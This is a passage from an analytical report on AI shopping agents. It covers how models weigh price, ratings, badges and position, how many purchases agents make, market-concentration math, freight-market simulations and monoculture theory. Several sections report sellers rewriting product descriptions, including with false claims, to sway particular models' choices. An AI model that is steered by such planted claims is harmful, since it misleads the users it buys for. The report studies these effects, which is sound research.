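The sentence also reduced the weight on ratings by between 45% and 75%, and the shop's "Overall Pick" badge stopped having a measurable effect on Claude and GPT-4.1. The models shifted weight from other features to price, as a sensible shopper would. If they had only become more consistent, all the weights would have increased.

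The instruction to ignore position worked much less well, possibly because a model compares prices openly in its reasoning, while position influences which products it considers before it starts comparing. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Either way, an agent that still favours the top row after being told not to fails the first part of the test for a disposition towards particular products.

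Stated needs can also affect how carefully an agent searches. In the test by Wadi and Ma that Nordqvist reports, the models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information separately. In some sessions, each request had a simulated cost of $10. The table shows how often the models found the lowest price by weight.

| Goal | Free information | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
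| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

When information was free, the models did only 5 percentage points worse with the vague goal. When they had to pay $10 for information, the gap grew to 54 points, and they often didn't check the package's weight at all. A user who gives a vague goal therefore also lets the agent decide how much effort to put into the purchase. Real assistants may face a milder version of this trade-off, because searching takes time and computing power.

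Agents' choices also follow a pattern when they get no guidance. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had four web agents carry out 14 tasks on copies of real websites, sometimes with a value such as frugality or tradition in the instructions and sometimes without one. When given no value, the agents leaned towards low prices and popular, well-rated options. The milk and headphones they bought were always among the cheapest 40% available, and they paid $44.26 for shoes on average, compared with an average price of $50.09.

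However, that result comes from 55 runs, about one for each agent and task, so it can't show whether the same agent would make the same choice again. Only three of the tasks involved buying goods in a shop, and a dozen or so purchases are weak evidence of a general preference for bargains.

Giving agents a value, such as tradition or frugality, changed their behavior. Agents with the same value followed more similar steps than agents with different values, and those asked for tradition looked for family-owned businesses. But promotional labels often interfered. When agents with the value "frugality" shopped for headphones, they consistently took the first pair with a discount badge, even though comparable pairs without one cost less. They were trying to be frugal, but they judged cheapness by the badge instead of the price.

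Another limit, seen in the four-agent test, is that agents' response to price can reverse. According to EconoTimes, when two retailers charged the same price, the agents chose the one with the better return policy 86% of the time. When a more trusted retailer charged more, they still recommended it in 72% of 275 comparisons. Discounts below 10% at the less trusted shop did not change their recommendations, and discounts above 50% made them avoid it. They seem to treat a very low price as a warning, which is reasonable.

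### A different answer at each level

Single picks are the least predictable. The ACES team's formula accounts for each product's identity, price, rating, reviews, badges and position. Its fit to the screenshot data implies that it typically assigned a probability of 34% to 40% to the product a model bought. A blind guess among the six or seven products that ever sold in a category would assign about 15%. Knowing a model's habits therefore more than doubles the probability assigned to the right product, but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty may come from the formula's simplicity rather than randomness in the model.

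Some single picks are predictable, though. In Chu and Hou's study, the real brand won every tie, and an agent that knows the user needs professional design software seems to choose Adobe every time. Chance matters most when several options are nearly equal, which is when the user loses least from the choice.

The distribution of a model's picks over many runs can be very steady, but it is specific to one combination of model, prompt and page. A model could pick a stapler in 80% of runs under one wording and 20% under another, and both figures could hold for months. To find the model's overall default, a researcher would have to average over the wordings buyers use and the pages shops display. Two researchers who used different mixes of wordings and pages could find different defaults for the same model, and both could be right about their own mix. A claim such as "Claude prefers the Fitbit"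 is therefore incomplete without a description of the test.

Models' response to product attributes comes closest to a disposition of the model itself. In ACES, lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews made all three models more likely to choose a product, in both rounds of tests and with both screenshots and text. The size of the response is less stable. The table shows how a 0.1-star increase in rating affects a product with a 10% share.

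| Format | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Text list | 23% | 26% | 16% |

The direction of the effect is the same in every case, and GPT-4.1 responds most strongly in both formats. But switching from screenshots to text changes Claude's response more than switching from Claude to GPT-4.1 does within either format. The exact weights therefore depend on the test as well as the model, although the ordering of the models is partly preserved.

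These findings suggest that an agent choosing among eight adequate staplers will usually avoid one that is clearly overpriced or badly rated, whichever model it uses. Its choice among the others will depend much more on brand, position, wording and chance. A user who adds "as cheap as possible" will probably get a different stapler.

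## What happens to a market when a few models make millions of purchases?

When a few models make millions of purchases, random differences between runs almost cancel out, but each model's default preferences still affect total sales. A change to one vendor's model can then shift a market in a day. Agents made well under 1% of online purchases in late 2026, so these effects have yet to reach most products.

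### How much agents buy now

Reports on AI shopping often mix up different measures. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, separates purchases that agents made themselves from visits that begin in an AI assistant and from sales in which AI played any part.

AI shopping advice is already common. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. One in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, according to Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026). AI traffic to US retail sites grew 91% in a year, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Before the season, the software company Salesforce forecast that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in global Cyber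 Week spending, as reported in International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026).

Completed purchases are far rarer. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents' share at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed over the same period in 2025. *美国黑五消费* (25号观察, 2026), a Chinese article on Black Friday, gives the highest estimate, 0.4% of online orders and 0.2% of their value.

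The highest figure for orders is about 25 times the lowest. Each company sees only its own customers, and many agents click through a shop's ordinary pages, where they are hard to tell from people. The two Chinese figures also don't fit Forter's data, where agent orders average $218 and direct purchases $98. At those averages, agents that placed 0.4% of orders would account for about 0.9% of spending, not 0.2%.

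Even so, agents may already be buying at a rate of millions of orders a year. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that agent spending through Stripe over the Black Friday to Cyber Monday weekend reached 115 times its 1 September level, equivalent to more than $1 billion a year. At $218 an order, that would be about 4.6 million purchases a year. But a holiday peak is a poor guide to the rest of the year, and 41% of the people who used an agent that weekend were first-time users.

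For now, models' defaults probably affect sales more through advice to shoppers than through purchases made by agents. If 20% of shoppers ask an AI first and a third of them buy its top suggestion, the model's default would determine almost 7% of purchases, many times the share that agents make themselves. The one-third figure is an assumption.

### Which agents buy, and where

Forter's data show how agent orders were divided among vendors.

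| Agent | Orders, 23–29 November | Orders, past 90 days | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | 47% | Shop's own pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | 15% | Shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | Protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | 8% | Shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | 3% | Shop's own pages |
| Google | 2% | 2% | Protocol |

If we count OpenAI's two agents together, the sum of squared shares for the last week of November is 0.36, slightly higher than the 0.33 we would get if three vendors split the purchases equally. The shares cover orders on Forter's network and could differ at shops that use another fraud checker. A vendor can run several models or change models without renaming its agent, so the table doesn't show how many purchases each model made.

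A vendor's share of agent orders can change quickly. Meta introduced Muse in September 2026, and Forter first detected it in the week of 21 September. By late November it was placing more than half of all agent orders. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* that downloads had passed 20 million, although downloads don't show how many people let it buy anything.

Muse also changed how agents see shops. In early September, agents placed 15% of their orders through shops' own pages and the rest through a *commerce protocol*, a standard way for a shop to hand its checkout to an agent. By the week of 23 November, shops' own pages accounted for 80% of orders. In the mock shop ACES, the "Overall Pick" badge had a much larger effect when models read a text list than when they saw a screenshot. A shift towards agents that use shops' own pages could therefore change the market's combined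 default even if every model stayed the same.

Shops can also keep agents out. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon first asked Meta to stop Muse from using its site, then blocked the agent in September, saying that it raised problems of security, privacy and openness. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Shopify, by contrast, welcomed Muse (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*).

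Blocking an agent from a store limits what it can buy, whatever its model prefers. In a test of four agents by Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company, only Grok's agent could reach Amazon's cart. If the same were true of all agent purchases, and AI vendors' shares matched those in Forter's latest week, a stapler sold only at Amazon could account for at most 19% of agent purchases.

### From choice shares to market shares

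A product's share of all agent purchases is

S = Σᵥ wᵥ sᵥ

where wᵥ is vendor *v*'s share of purchases and sᵥ is the product's choice share under that vendor's model. Suppose three vendors make 60%, 25% and 15% of purchases, and their models choose a certain fitness watch in 25%, 25% and 45% of runs. Its market share is

0.60 × 25% + 0.25 × 25% + 0.15 × 45% = 28%

The choice shares are roughly those of the Fitbit Inspire in ACES, but the vendor shares are invented. If the vendor whose model favours the watch grew to 60% and the other two fell to a combined 40%, the watch's market share would rise 9 points to 37%. This gain would come from a change in which assistant people use, with no change to the watch, its price or any model.

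Run-to-run noise has almost no effect at this scale. If each purchase is independent and a product has a 50% share, the standard error over a million purchases is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000,000) = 0.0005

or 0.05 percentage points, which is 500 sales. In a niche with 400 purchases a year, however, chance would still move a 50% share by about 2.5 points.

Differences in wording average out too, because users phrase their requests in many ways. The choice share in the formula is therefore an average over the wordings people use and the pages agents see. Influences that affect many purchases at once don't average out. For example, if a large shop moves a stapler to the top row, every agent that visits sees the change.

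A model's default doesn't average out either, and neither does an update to it. If a model that makes 25% of purchases becomes 25 points less likely to choose a product, about as large a fall as the Fitbit Versa's in the Gemini upgrade, the product's market share drops by

0.25 × 25 = 6.25 points

In the example, the watch's share of purchases would fall from 28% to 21.75%. Over a million purchases, its maker would lose 62,500 of 280,000 sales, or 22%. This could happen overnight if the vendor switched every user at once, whereas human shoppers usually change their habits one at a time.

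Having more vendors softens such shocks if their updates are unrelated. Suppose each vendor's next update raises or lowers the share of times its models choose a product by 10 percentage points, independently of the others. Once every vendor has updated, the typical change in the product's market share is 10 × √(Σ wᵥ²) percentage points, where wᵥ is the share of all purchases made by vendor v's models.

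| Vendors' shares of purchases | Typical change in the product's share |
|---|---|
| One vendor with 100% | 10 points |
| 60%, 25% and 15% | 6.7 points |
| Forter's shares for 23–29 November | 6.0 points |
| Ten vendors with 10% each | 3.2 points |

If all the updates moved the same way, perhaps because the models had learned from the same data, the change would be 10 points in every row. A market with ten vendors could then be as exposed to updates as a market with one.

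Agreement between models also affects how many products sell. The sum of squared shares across staplers would be 0.445 if the three vendors in the example each always bought a different stapler, and 1 if they all always bought the same one.

Today the effect on total sales would be tiny, because people still make nearly all purchases. If agents placed 0.4% of orders, a 6.25-point swing in a product's share of agents' orders would move its share of all orders by 0.025 points. If they placed 20%, the same swing would move it by 1.25 points.

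### What happens when prices and capacity react

The formula assumes that nothing else changes when agents all choose the same product. In a real market, the seller might run out of stock or raise the price, and the sales would bring in new reviews. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated these reactions in a market for road freight, where models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made about 190,000 choices.

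Each simulation had 50 shippers, which needed goods moved, and 20 carriers with trucks. On each of 30 days, it worked as follows:

1. A model acting for each shipper read a list of carriers with their prices, ratings and sizes, and ranked its top three.
2. The shipper's load went to the first of these that still had room. If all three were full, the load didn't move.
3. Carriers raised their prices if they had received more freight than they could carry, and lowered them if they had received less.
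4. Each completed load produced a review, which was more likely to be positive if the carrier was reliable.

The price rule was

new price = old price × [1 + 0.10 × (demand / capacity − 1)]

within upper and lower limits. A carrier that received three times as much freight as it could handle would therefore charge 20% more the next day.

On the first day, when every agent could choose from all 20 carriers, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. Different models given the same set of carriers had the same favourite. In one set, the favourite combined a low price with high reliability, so the models seem to have agreed because it was a sensible choice rather than because they shared an arbitrary taste.

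Most of this concentration faded. With OpenAI's model, the three most popular carriers together received 79% of first choices on day one and about 42% by the end, compared with 18% when agents chose at random. In one run, the first-day favourite raised its price to the upper limit within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%.

The favourite carrier lost its lead mainly because its capacity was limited. When it was full, it turned loads away, so shippers had to use others. Ezaki and colleagues tested this by making prices react only a fifth as strongly. The favourite then lost its lead more slowly but ended with about the same share.

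The overflow also gave unknown carriers a chance. One with a true reliability of 0.90 began with a rating of 0.25, based on only four reviews. It carried 81 loads during the month and finished with a rating of 0.84. Without the overflow, a carrier with no record might never have been chosen, and so never have earned a rating.

The correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 on the simulation's scale and halved the shippers' average gain. Shippers did not bear this cost equally. In one run, those told to put cost first paid an average of 0.50 in the last week, while those told to put reliability first paid 1.48.

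Concentration lasted longer when agents saw longer lists. The table shows the three most popular carriers' share of first choices at the end of the month.

| Model | Lists of up to 10 carriers | List of 20 carriers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini | 26–31% | 43% |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25–31% | 25–31% |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | 51% |

When the favourite carrier was on the list, agents chose it 57% of the time from lists of three and 14% of the time from lists of twenty. But a random list of three included it only 15% of the time, while lists of twenty always did, so it received about 9% of all choices with short lists and 14% with long ones. A platform that shows each agent a different short list prevents them from all choosing the same carrier.

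Final concentration also varied widely between sets of carriers. With lists of twenty, the top three carriers finished with less than 35% of first choices in some runs and more than 60% in others. Showing carriers' true reliability instead of their customer ratings made no detectable difference. But unreliable carriers delivered as well as any others in this simulation, so the test can't show whether better information helps when quality matters.

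Showing agents how much room each carrier had left was the most effective remedy. It cut the top three carriers' final share from 46% in the comparison runs to 29%, and the shippers' average gain rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Agents could see a carrier filling up and choose another before it was full. Dividing the shippers among all three models lowered the top three carriers' share only to 41%, a difference that chance could explain.

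Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day concentration as an upper limit because all 50 shippers used the same prompt apart from their stated priority. Companies that wrote their own prompts and software might make less similar choices.

### Would the same thing happen with staplers?

The correction would probably be weaker for staplers, because a manufacturer can usually make more of them, and for software, which has no practical supply limit. Hotels and airlines are closer to the freight market, since a hotel with 80 rooms can't accept 200 bookings for one night. This matters for current agents because FinWave Japan reports that travel made up more than 40% of agent spending through Stripe in early to mid-November, before retail made up 63% on Black Friday.

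Without a capacity limit, reviews could push the other way. A product that sells more collects more reviews, and all three models in ACES were more likely to choose products with more reviews. If prices and ratings stay fixed and new reviews come only from these sales, the ACES formula implies that a product's initial advantage grows until

final odds = (initial odds)^(1 / (1 − β))

where β is the model's weight on the logarithm of the number of reviews. Take two staplers with the same number of reviews, one of which has 1.1 to 1 odds of winning. It starts with 52% of sales. Over time, its share would rise to 54% with Claude Sonnet 4, 55% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 59% with GPT-4.1, which gives reviews the most weight.

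Because β is below 1 for all three models, an early lead that came only from luck would eventually fade, while a real advantage would grow. If β were 1 or more, one stapler would end up with almost all the sales. The calculation extends the formula well beyond the conditions ACES tested, and people still write most reviews, so it shows only which way agents' purchases could push a market.

### How sellers respond

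Sellers can also change what agents see. Allouah and colleagues tested this in ACES with a second model that rewrote product descriptions. For each kind of product and each shopping model, they recorded 200 choices and picked one product with at least some sales. They gave the writing model a screenshot of the shop, the product's features and every competing product's share of sales, and told it to make the description more appealing without inventing features. They then repeated the 200 trials with the products in the same positions.

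| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in share | +2.7 points | +5.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Largest gain | Toilet paper, +15.4 | Mousepad, +21.8 | iPhone cover, +23.6 |
| Second-largest gain | iPhone cover, +9.0 | Office lamp, +16.3 | Toothpaste, +9.0 |

The change was not statistically significant in 75% of the combinations of product and model. The six significant gains, two for each model, account for most of the average change. If each model's average weights the eight kinds of product equally, the six kinds without a significant gain changed by between −0.5 and +1.2 points on average, depending on the model. A single rewrite will therefore probably do little for a seller, but it has a modest chance of producing a very large gain.

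With 200 trials before and after, though, the test could easily miss a gain of 5 points. For a seller with thousands of orders, even a gain that small could be worth far more than a new description costs.

Tuning a product description to one model is more profitable when that model makes most of the purchases. Suppose agents make a million purchases, each extra sale earns $10 in profit, and it costs $100,000 to find a description that raises a product's share of choices by 5 percentage points with one vendor's model and has no effect on others. The description would add $500,000 in profit if that model made all the purchases, but only $50,000, less than it cost to find, if the model made a tenth of them.

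| Vendor's share of purchases | Extra sales | Profit after the cost of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30,000 | $200,000 |
| 25% | 12,500 | $25,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 | −$50,000 |

Tuning a product description to one vendor's model costs a seller the same whatever the vendor's size, but a larger vendor brings more sales to cover that cost. A description that appeals to every model would be profitable however purchases were divided among vendors, so sellers can profit from tuning when models share preferences, as they can when one vendor dominates.

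When models have different preferences, a product description tuned for one can lose sales with another. Chu and Hou found that more aggressive false claims helped an invented brand with GPT-4o-mini but hurt it with Claude. If a description gained 5 points with one vendor's model and lost 5 with all the others, it would raise total sales only if that model made more than half of all purchases. A shop that can recognize each agent could avoid this problem by showing each a different description. Forter already advises shops to recognize agents that sign their requests to prove their identity.

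Competitors can tune their descriptions too. If all eight sellers raised their products' scores by the same amount, the ACES formula would give every product the same share as before, and each seller would have paid for the tuning. Allouah and colleagues changed only one product at a time, so the gains they measured don't show what would happen if competitors also tuned their descriptions. A model update could also erase a seller's gains, which makes expensive tuning riskier.

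Advertising may become less useful. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that online ads aimed at humans influence agents less than they influence people. The models tested in ACES were also less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored", although a better position could offset this. Allouah and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead make money by improving sellers' product titles and pictures.

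A company that provides an agent may have a financial interest in what the agent buys. Landymore reports that Muse is free to use and that Meta hopes to cover its costs with fees on Muse's purchases. If the fee were a percentage of the price, Meta would earn more when Muse bought the $20 stapler than when it bought the $10 one.

### Can mistaken choices lower prices?

An agent that misjudges what its user wants can still save that user money, because sellers set prices according to how buyers react. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices lower market prices, sometimes enough to leave consumers better off despite the agents' mistakes.

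A simple example shows how this can happen. *Price elasticity* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If it is a constant ε greater than 1 and a stapler costs *c* to make, the seller's most profitable price is

p = c × ε / (ε − 1)

Suppose the stapler costs $5 to make. If people shopping for themselves have an elasticity of 2, the seller charges $10. If agents care more about price than their users do and have an elasticity of 3, the seller charges $7.50. Some users now get a cheaper stapler when they would have preferred to pay for a better one. If that mistake costs them $1 on average, the $2.50 price drop still leaves them $1.50 better off. Anyone who buys the same stapler without an agent saves the full $2.50.

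The effect reverses if agents give price less weight than their users do. Users then get the wrong product and pay more for it. The price weights in ACES work as elasticities for products with a small market share, so they can indicate how much the choice of model might matter.

| Buyers | Elasticity | Price of a stapler that costs $5 to make |
|---|---|---|
| All GPT-4.1 | 1.61 | $13.17 |
| All Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.62 | $13.03 |
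| All Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.19 | $9.20 |
| Agents told to focus on price (assumed) | 5 | $6.25 |

These prices assume that rivals' prices stay fixed and that the seller faces only one kind of buyer, so they aren't forecasts. The last row is a rough guess, based on all three models giving price at least three times as much weight when told that the user was price sensitive. If many users told their agents that they were price sensitive, sellers would have a reason to cut prices for everyone.

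Randomness in agents' choices can raise prices, even though its effect on market shares averages out over many purchases. In the formula behind ACES, doubling the randomness halves the weight an agent gives to price. If that lowered the elasticity from 4 to 2, the price of the stapler that costs the seller $5 would rise from $6.67 to $10, because a seller who raised the price would lose fewer customers.

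A strong default can also let the seller of the favoured product charge more without improving it. In the ACES formula, a product's elasticity is its price weight multiplied by 1 − *s*, where *s* is its share of purchases. With a price weight of 4, a stapler that gets 10% of purchases at its most profitable price has an elasticity of 3.6, and its seller charges $6.92. If it gets 50% of purchases, its elasticity is 2 and the seller charges $10.

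According to Hadfield and Koh, prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is too small to affect prices and agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But prices start to reflect agents' biases instead when many agents share the same one. A stapler might become expensive because something in its listing makes one model more likely to choose it, and manufacturers would then have a reason to make more staplers like it.

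Other effects of AI on prices could be larger. Agents can compare more shops than a person would, which should increase competition. Hadfield and Koh also discuss a model in which an assistant biases its recommendations to push a monopolist's price down. But sellers use software too, and in experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

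## Is it harmful if everyone's agent chooses alike?

It can be, but for most shopping the harm is less direct than the best-known theory suggests. That theory shows that a *monoculture*, in which many decision makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, can lead to worse decisions even when the shared algorithm is better than the methods it replaces. But the theory is about employers who compete for the same few people, whereas a million shoppers can all buy the same lamp. In shopping, agreement does harm only if stock is limited, the agents make the same mistakes, variety disappears or new sellers can't get started.

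### How a better ranking can leave both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool:

1. Each firm chooses between its own recruiter's ranking of the candidates and a more accurate ranking that a vendor sells to both.
2. Chance decides which firm hires first.
3. That firm hires the top person on its list. The other firm then hires the highest person on its list who is still available.

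Two recruiters make separate mistakes, but two firms that use the vendor get the same list with the same mistakes.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by *q*, so a lower *q* means a more accurate ranking. If *q* is 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the vendor, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

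| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The vendor | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by switching to the vendor, whatever the other firm does. But when both switch, each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 it got before. The vendor's list puts the best candidate last 12.7% of the time, and then neither firm hires that person. With two recruiters, the best candidate goes unhired less often, 11.6% of the time, because the second firm often corrects the first firm's mistake.

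Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some level of vendor accuracy produces this trap whenever two conditions hold:

- When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still worth more on average than its second choice. A fresh ranking is then valuable to the firm that hires second.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

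The proof starts with a firm whose rival uses the vendor. The firm prefers its own recruiter if the vendor is only as accurate as a recruiter, and prefers the vendor if it is nearly perfect, so at some accuracy in between it is indifferent. It would still gain there if its rival went back to a recruiter. The same is true for the rival, so both would gain by going back together. If the vendor is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if they both used recruiters.

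The loss in the example is tiny, but it can be larger. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes two firms that together have jobs for half of all applicants. Half of the applicants are highly productive. Each firm's AI reads either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If one reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same type of document.

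### A limit on the loss

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) later proved a limit on this harm in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. When each firm chooses the ranking that suits it best, the firms together still get at least half the best possible total value, regardless of the number of firms or rankings.

To see why, consider the people firms would hire in the best arrangement. In the selfish arrangement, rivals may hire some of them first. If those people account for at least half of the group's total value, the selfish arrangement reaches at least half of the best total. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available, and each firm could claim its part by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms together must already be getting at least that much.

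A twofold difference would be large, but it is the worst case. In the example with three candidates, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the vendor and the other its recruiter, which is only 1.4% better than having both use the vendor.

The proof that the loss is at most twofold assumes that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as rankings become systematically biased, and with extreme bias there is no limit on the loss. This matters for shopping because some models are more likely to choose products with made-up evidence in their descriptions. If that evidence regularly leads them to rank a worse product above a better one, the twofold limit no longer applies.

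Firms can also reduce the loss if some of them depart from the list. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, find that total welfare can improve greatly if firms pursuing the same candidates take that overlap into account.

### Which objections survive?

A common objection to monoculture is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it rejects can't get a job anywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the second of whom also co-wrote the original result, reply that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. With three candidates and two jobs, one person always misses out. If all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate misses out a third of the time whether the employers share a ranking (2 of the 6 possible rankings) or use separate ones (12 of the 36 possible pairs).

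This reply doesn't work for shopping, because nothing fixes the number of sellers that receive orders. If three manufacturers each offer a lamp and every agent buys the same one, the other two manufacturers sell nothing. Hedden and Raghavan recognize the problem in film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor. They expect competition to limit it, since few people would watch a ceremony that repeated the last one. A shopping agent has less reason to choose differently from other agents, because its user rarely cares what a stranger's agent bought.

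Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that one algorithm uses less information than many. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate rankings hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate ranking. But firms that shared an average of all the separate rankings did best. The single shared ranking therefore did worse because it used too little information, not because the firms agreed. An agent that consulted several models before buying a stapler might likewise choose better, even though this would make everyone's purchases more alike.

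### Can agents differ when it pays to differ?

Ballestero and colleagues tested whether models can avoid each other's choices. They asked 301 people and 16 models 12 open questions, such as naming any city in the world. One group only had to give a valid answer, another earned a reward for matching a partner's answer, and a third for giving a different answer from a partner's. The table shows how often two answers matched.

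| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models did respond to the reward for differing. Compared with the first row, matches fell by about half between copies of a model, by almost 80% between different models, and by about 70% between people. The models still matched more often than people because they started out much more alike.

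Individual models varied widely. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 65% of the time when they could give any answer and 11% when the goal was to differ. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 92% and 93%.

Most models seemed to understand the task. They looked for obscure answers in their written reasoning, but two copies of a model often chose the same one. The models could also produce other answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature also reduced matches, but not to the human level.

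The comparison with people isn't exact, because people could earn a real dollar while the models were only told there would be a reward. The prompts that offered a reward also told models to think thoroughly. Adding that instruction to the plain request cut matches between copies from 57% to 45% among the models still available, so more thinking may explain part of the drop. The models also date from November 2025 or earlier.

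The first row is closest to ordinary shopping, because users don't ask their agents to avoid what others buy. The last row matters more when buyers' choices interfere with each other.

### When stock runs out or mistakes coincide

Suppose 100 agents each need a room, and ten equally good hotels have ten rooms each. If all the agents try the same hotel first, 90 of them have to try again. If each picks a hotel at random, only about 12 have to try again. On a site that shows which rooms are free, trying again takes seconds, so being turned away once does little harm. But a crowded hotel may also raise its price, as the busiest carrier did in the freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues.

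Even when there is plenty of stock, agents that choose alike can all make the same mistake. If each of a million agents has a separate 5% chance of buying a faulty heater, about 50,000 households get one. If the agents all make the same choice, there is a 5% chance that all million households get one, and otherwise none do. The average is 50,000 in both cases, but in the second, a million heaters could need recalling at once, and there might be too few safe ones to replace them.

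On the other hand, a mistake that affects everyone is easier to notice, and the vendor may be able to fix it with one update. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that hiring discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

The evidence on whether shopping agents share mistakes is mixed. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others, which found that models' wrong answers are highly correlated. But in Manic's Christmas shopping test, Claude Opus never bought the fake deal, while other models often did.

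Models may also rely on different sources. In May 2026, France's competition authority asked ChatGPT and Gemini 550 shopping questions. According to the trade publication PPC Land, ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4% of the questions about finding a product, while Gemini's most common source was YouTube, at 19.4%. The authority warns that its results aren't statistically significant. Even with different sources, the models could recommend the same product.

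### Lost variety

Less variety doesn't always leave buyers worse off. Suppose 60% of people who ask for "a good lamp" want warm light and 40% want bright light, but the agent can't tell who wants which. If it always buys the warm lamp, 60% of users get what they want. If it buys the warm lamp at random 60% of the time, only 52% do:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Random variety can therefore serve users worse than a uniform default. The larger risk is that the manufacturer of the bright lamp eventually loses so many orders that it stops making the lamp, and then even users who ask for bright light can't get it.

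Agents still make well under 1% of online purchases, so it is too early to see such an effect in the range of products on sale. But Rienecker and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini favoured American brands across the different kinds of consumer in their questions, which is some evidence of the first step towards it. If a model recommends the same brands to a bargain hunter and an environmentalist, its recommendations may not reflect real differences between them. However, other tests show that agents often change their choice when the user states a specific need.

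### New sellers

Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. Someone has to buy an unfamiliar product before anyone can learn that it is good. But no one wants their agent to buy a car that is probably worse, just to gather information for future buyers.

Suppose an established lamp satisfies 70% of its buyers and a new one would satisfy 80%. The new lamp has only five reviews, and agents always buy the lamp with the better record. There is a 26% chance that three or fewer of the reviews are positive, which gives the new lamp a record of 60% or below. Agents then stop buying it, so it never gets the reviews that would correct its record. If three groups of agents each relied on five reviews of their own, the chance of all three rejecting the lamp would be only 1.8%.

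Hedden and Raghavan prove more generally that, over a long enough series of purchases, agents that all learn from one shared record are more likely to miss the better of two options than agents split into groups with separate records.

Having more AI vendors might not provide this protection in shopping. The separate groups in the proof can't see each other's results, but online shops show the same ratings and reviews to everyone. Agents from five vendors could all read the same reviews and give up on the new lamp, unless their models weigh reviews differently.

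Exploration also comes from other sources. Hedden and Raghavan point out that platforms such as Google and Netflix deliberately show some less certain options, and that even a few users who don't follow recommendations can produce enough information. People also still make nearly all online purchases and can review products that agents ignore, though there would be fewer of these purchases and reviews if agents took over most buying.

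In Chu and Hou's tests, models always chose the known brand when the products were otherwise equal. Newcomers did get work in the freight simulation, but mainly because the favourite had no capacity left. That won't help newcomers competing with a lamp manufacturer that can always produce more.

### What could the remedies change?

Users can counter the loss of variety by telling their agents more about what they want, because people with different needs then get different products. But the added detail may also make different agents agree more about what to buy for any one user. In the mock shop ACES, telling three models in one sentence that the user was price sensitive almost eliminated the disagreement between them. If most users added that same sentence, purchases could become more concentrated than before.

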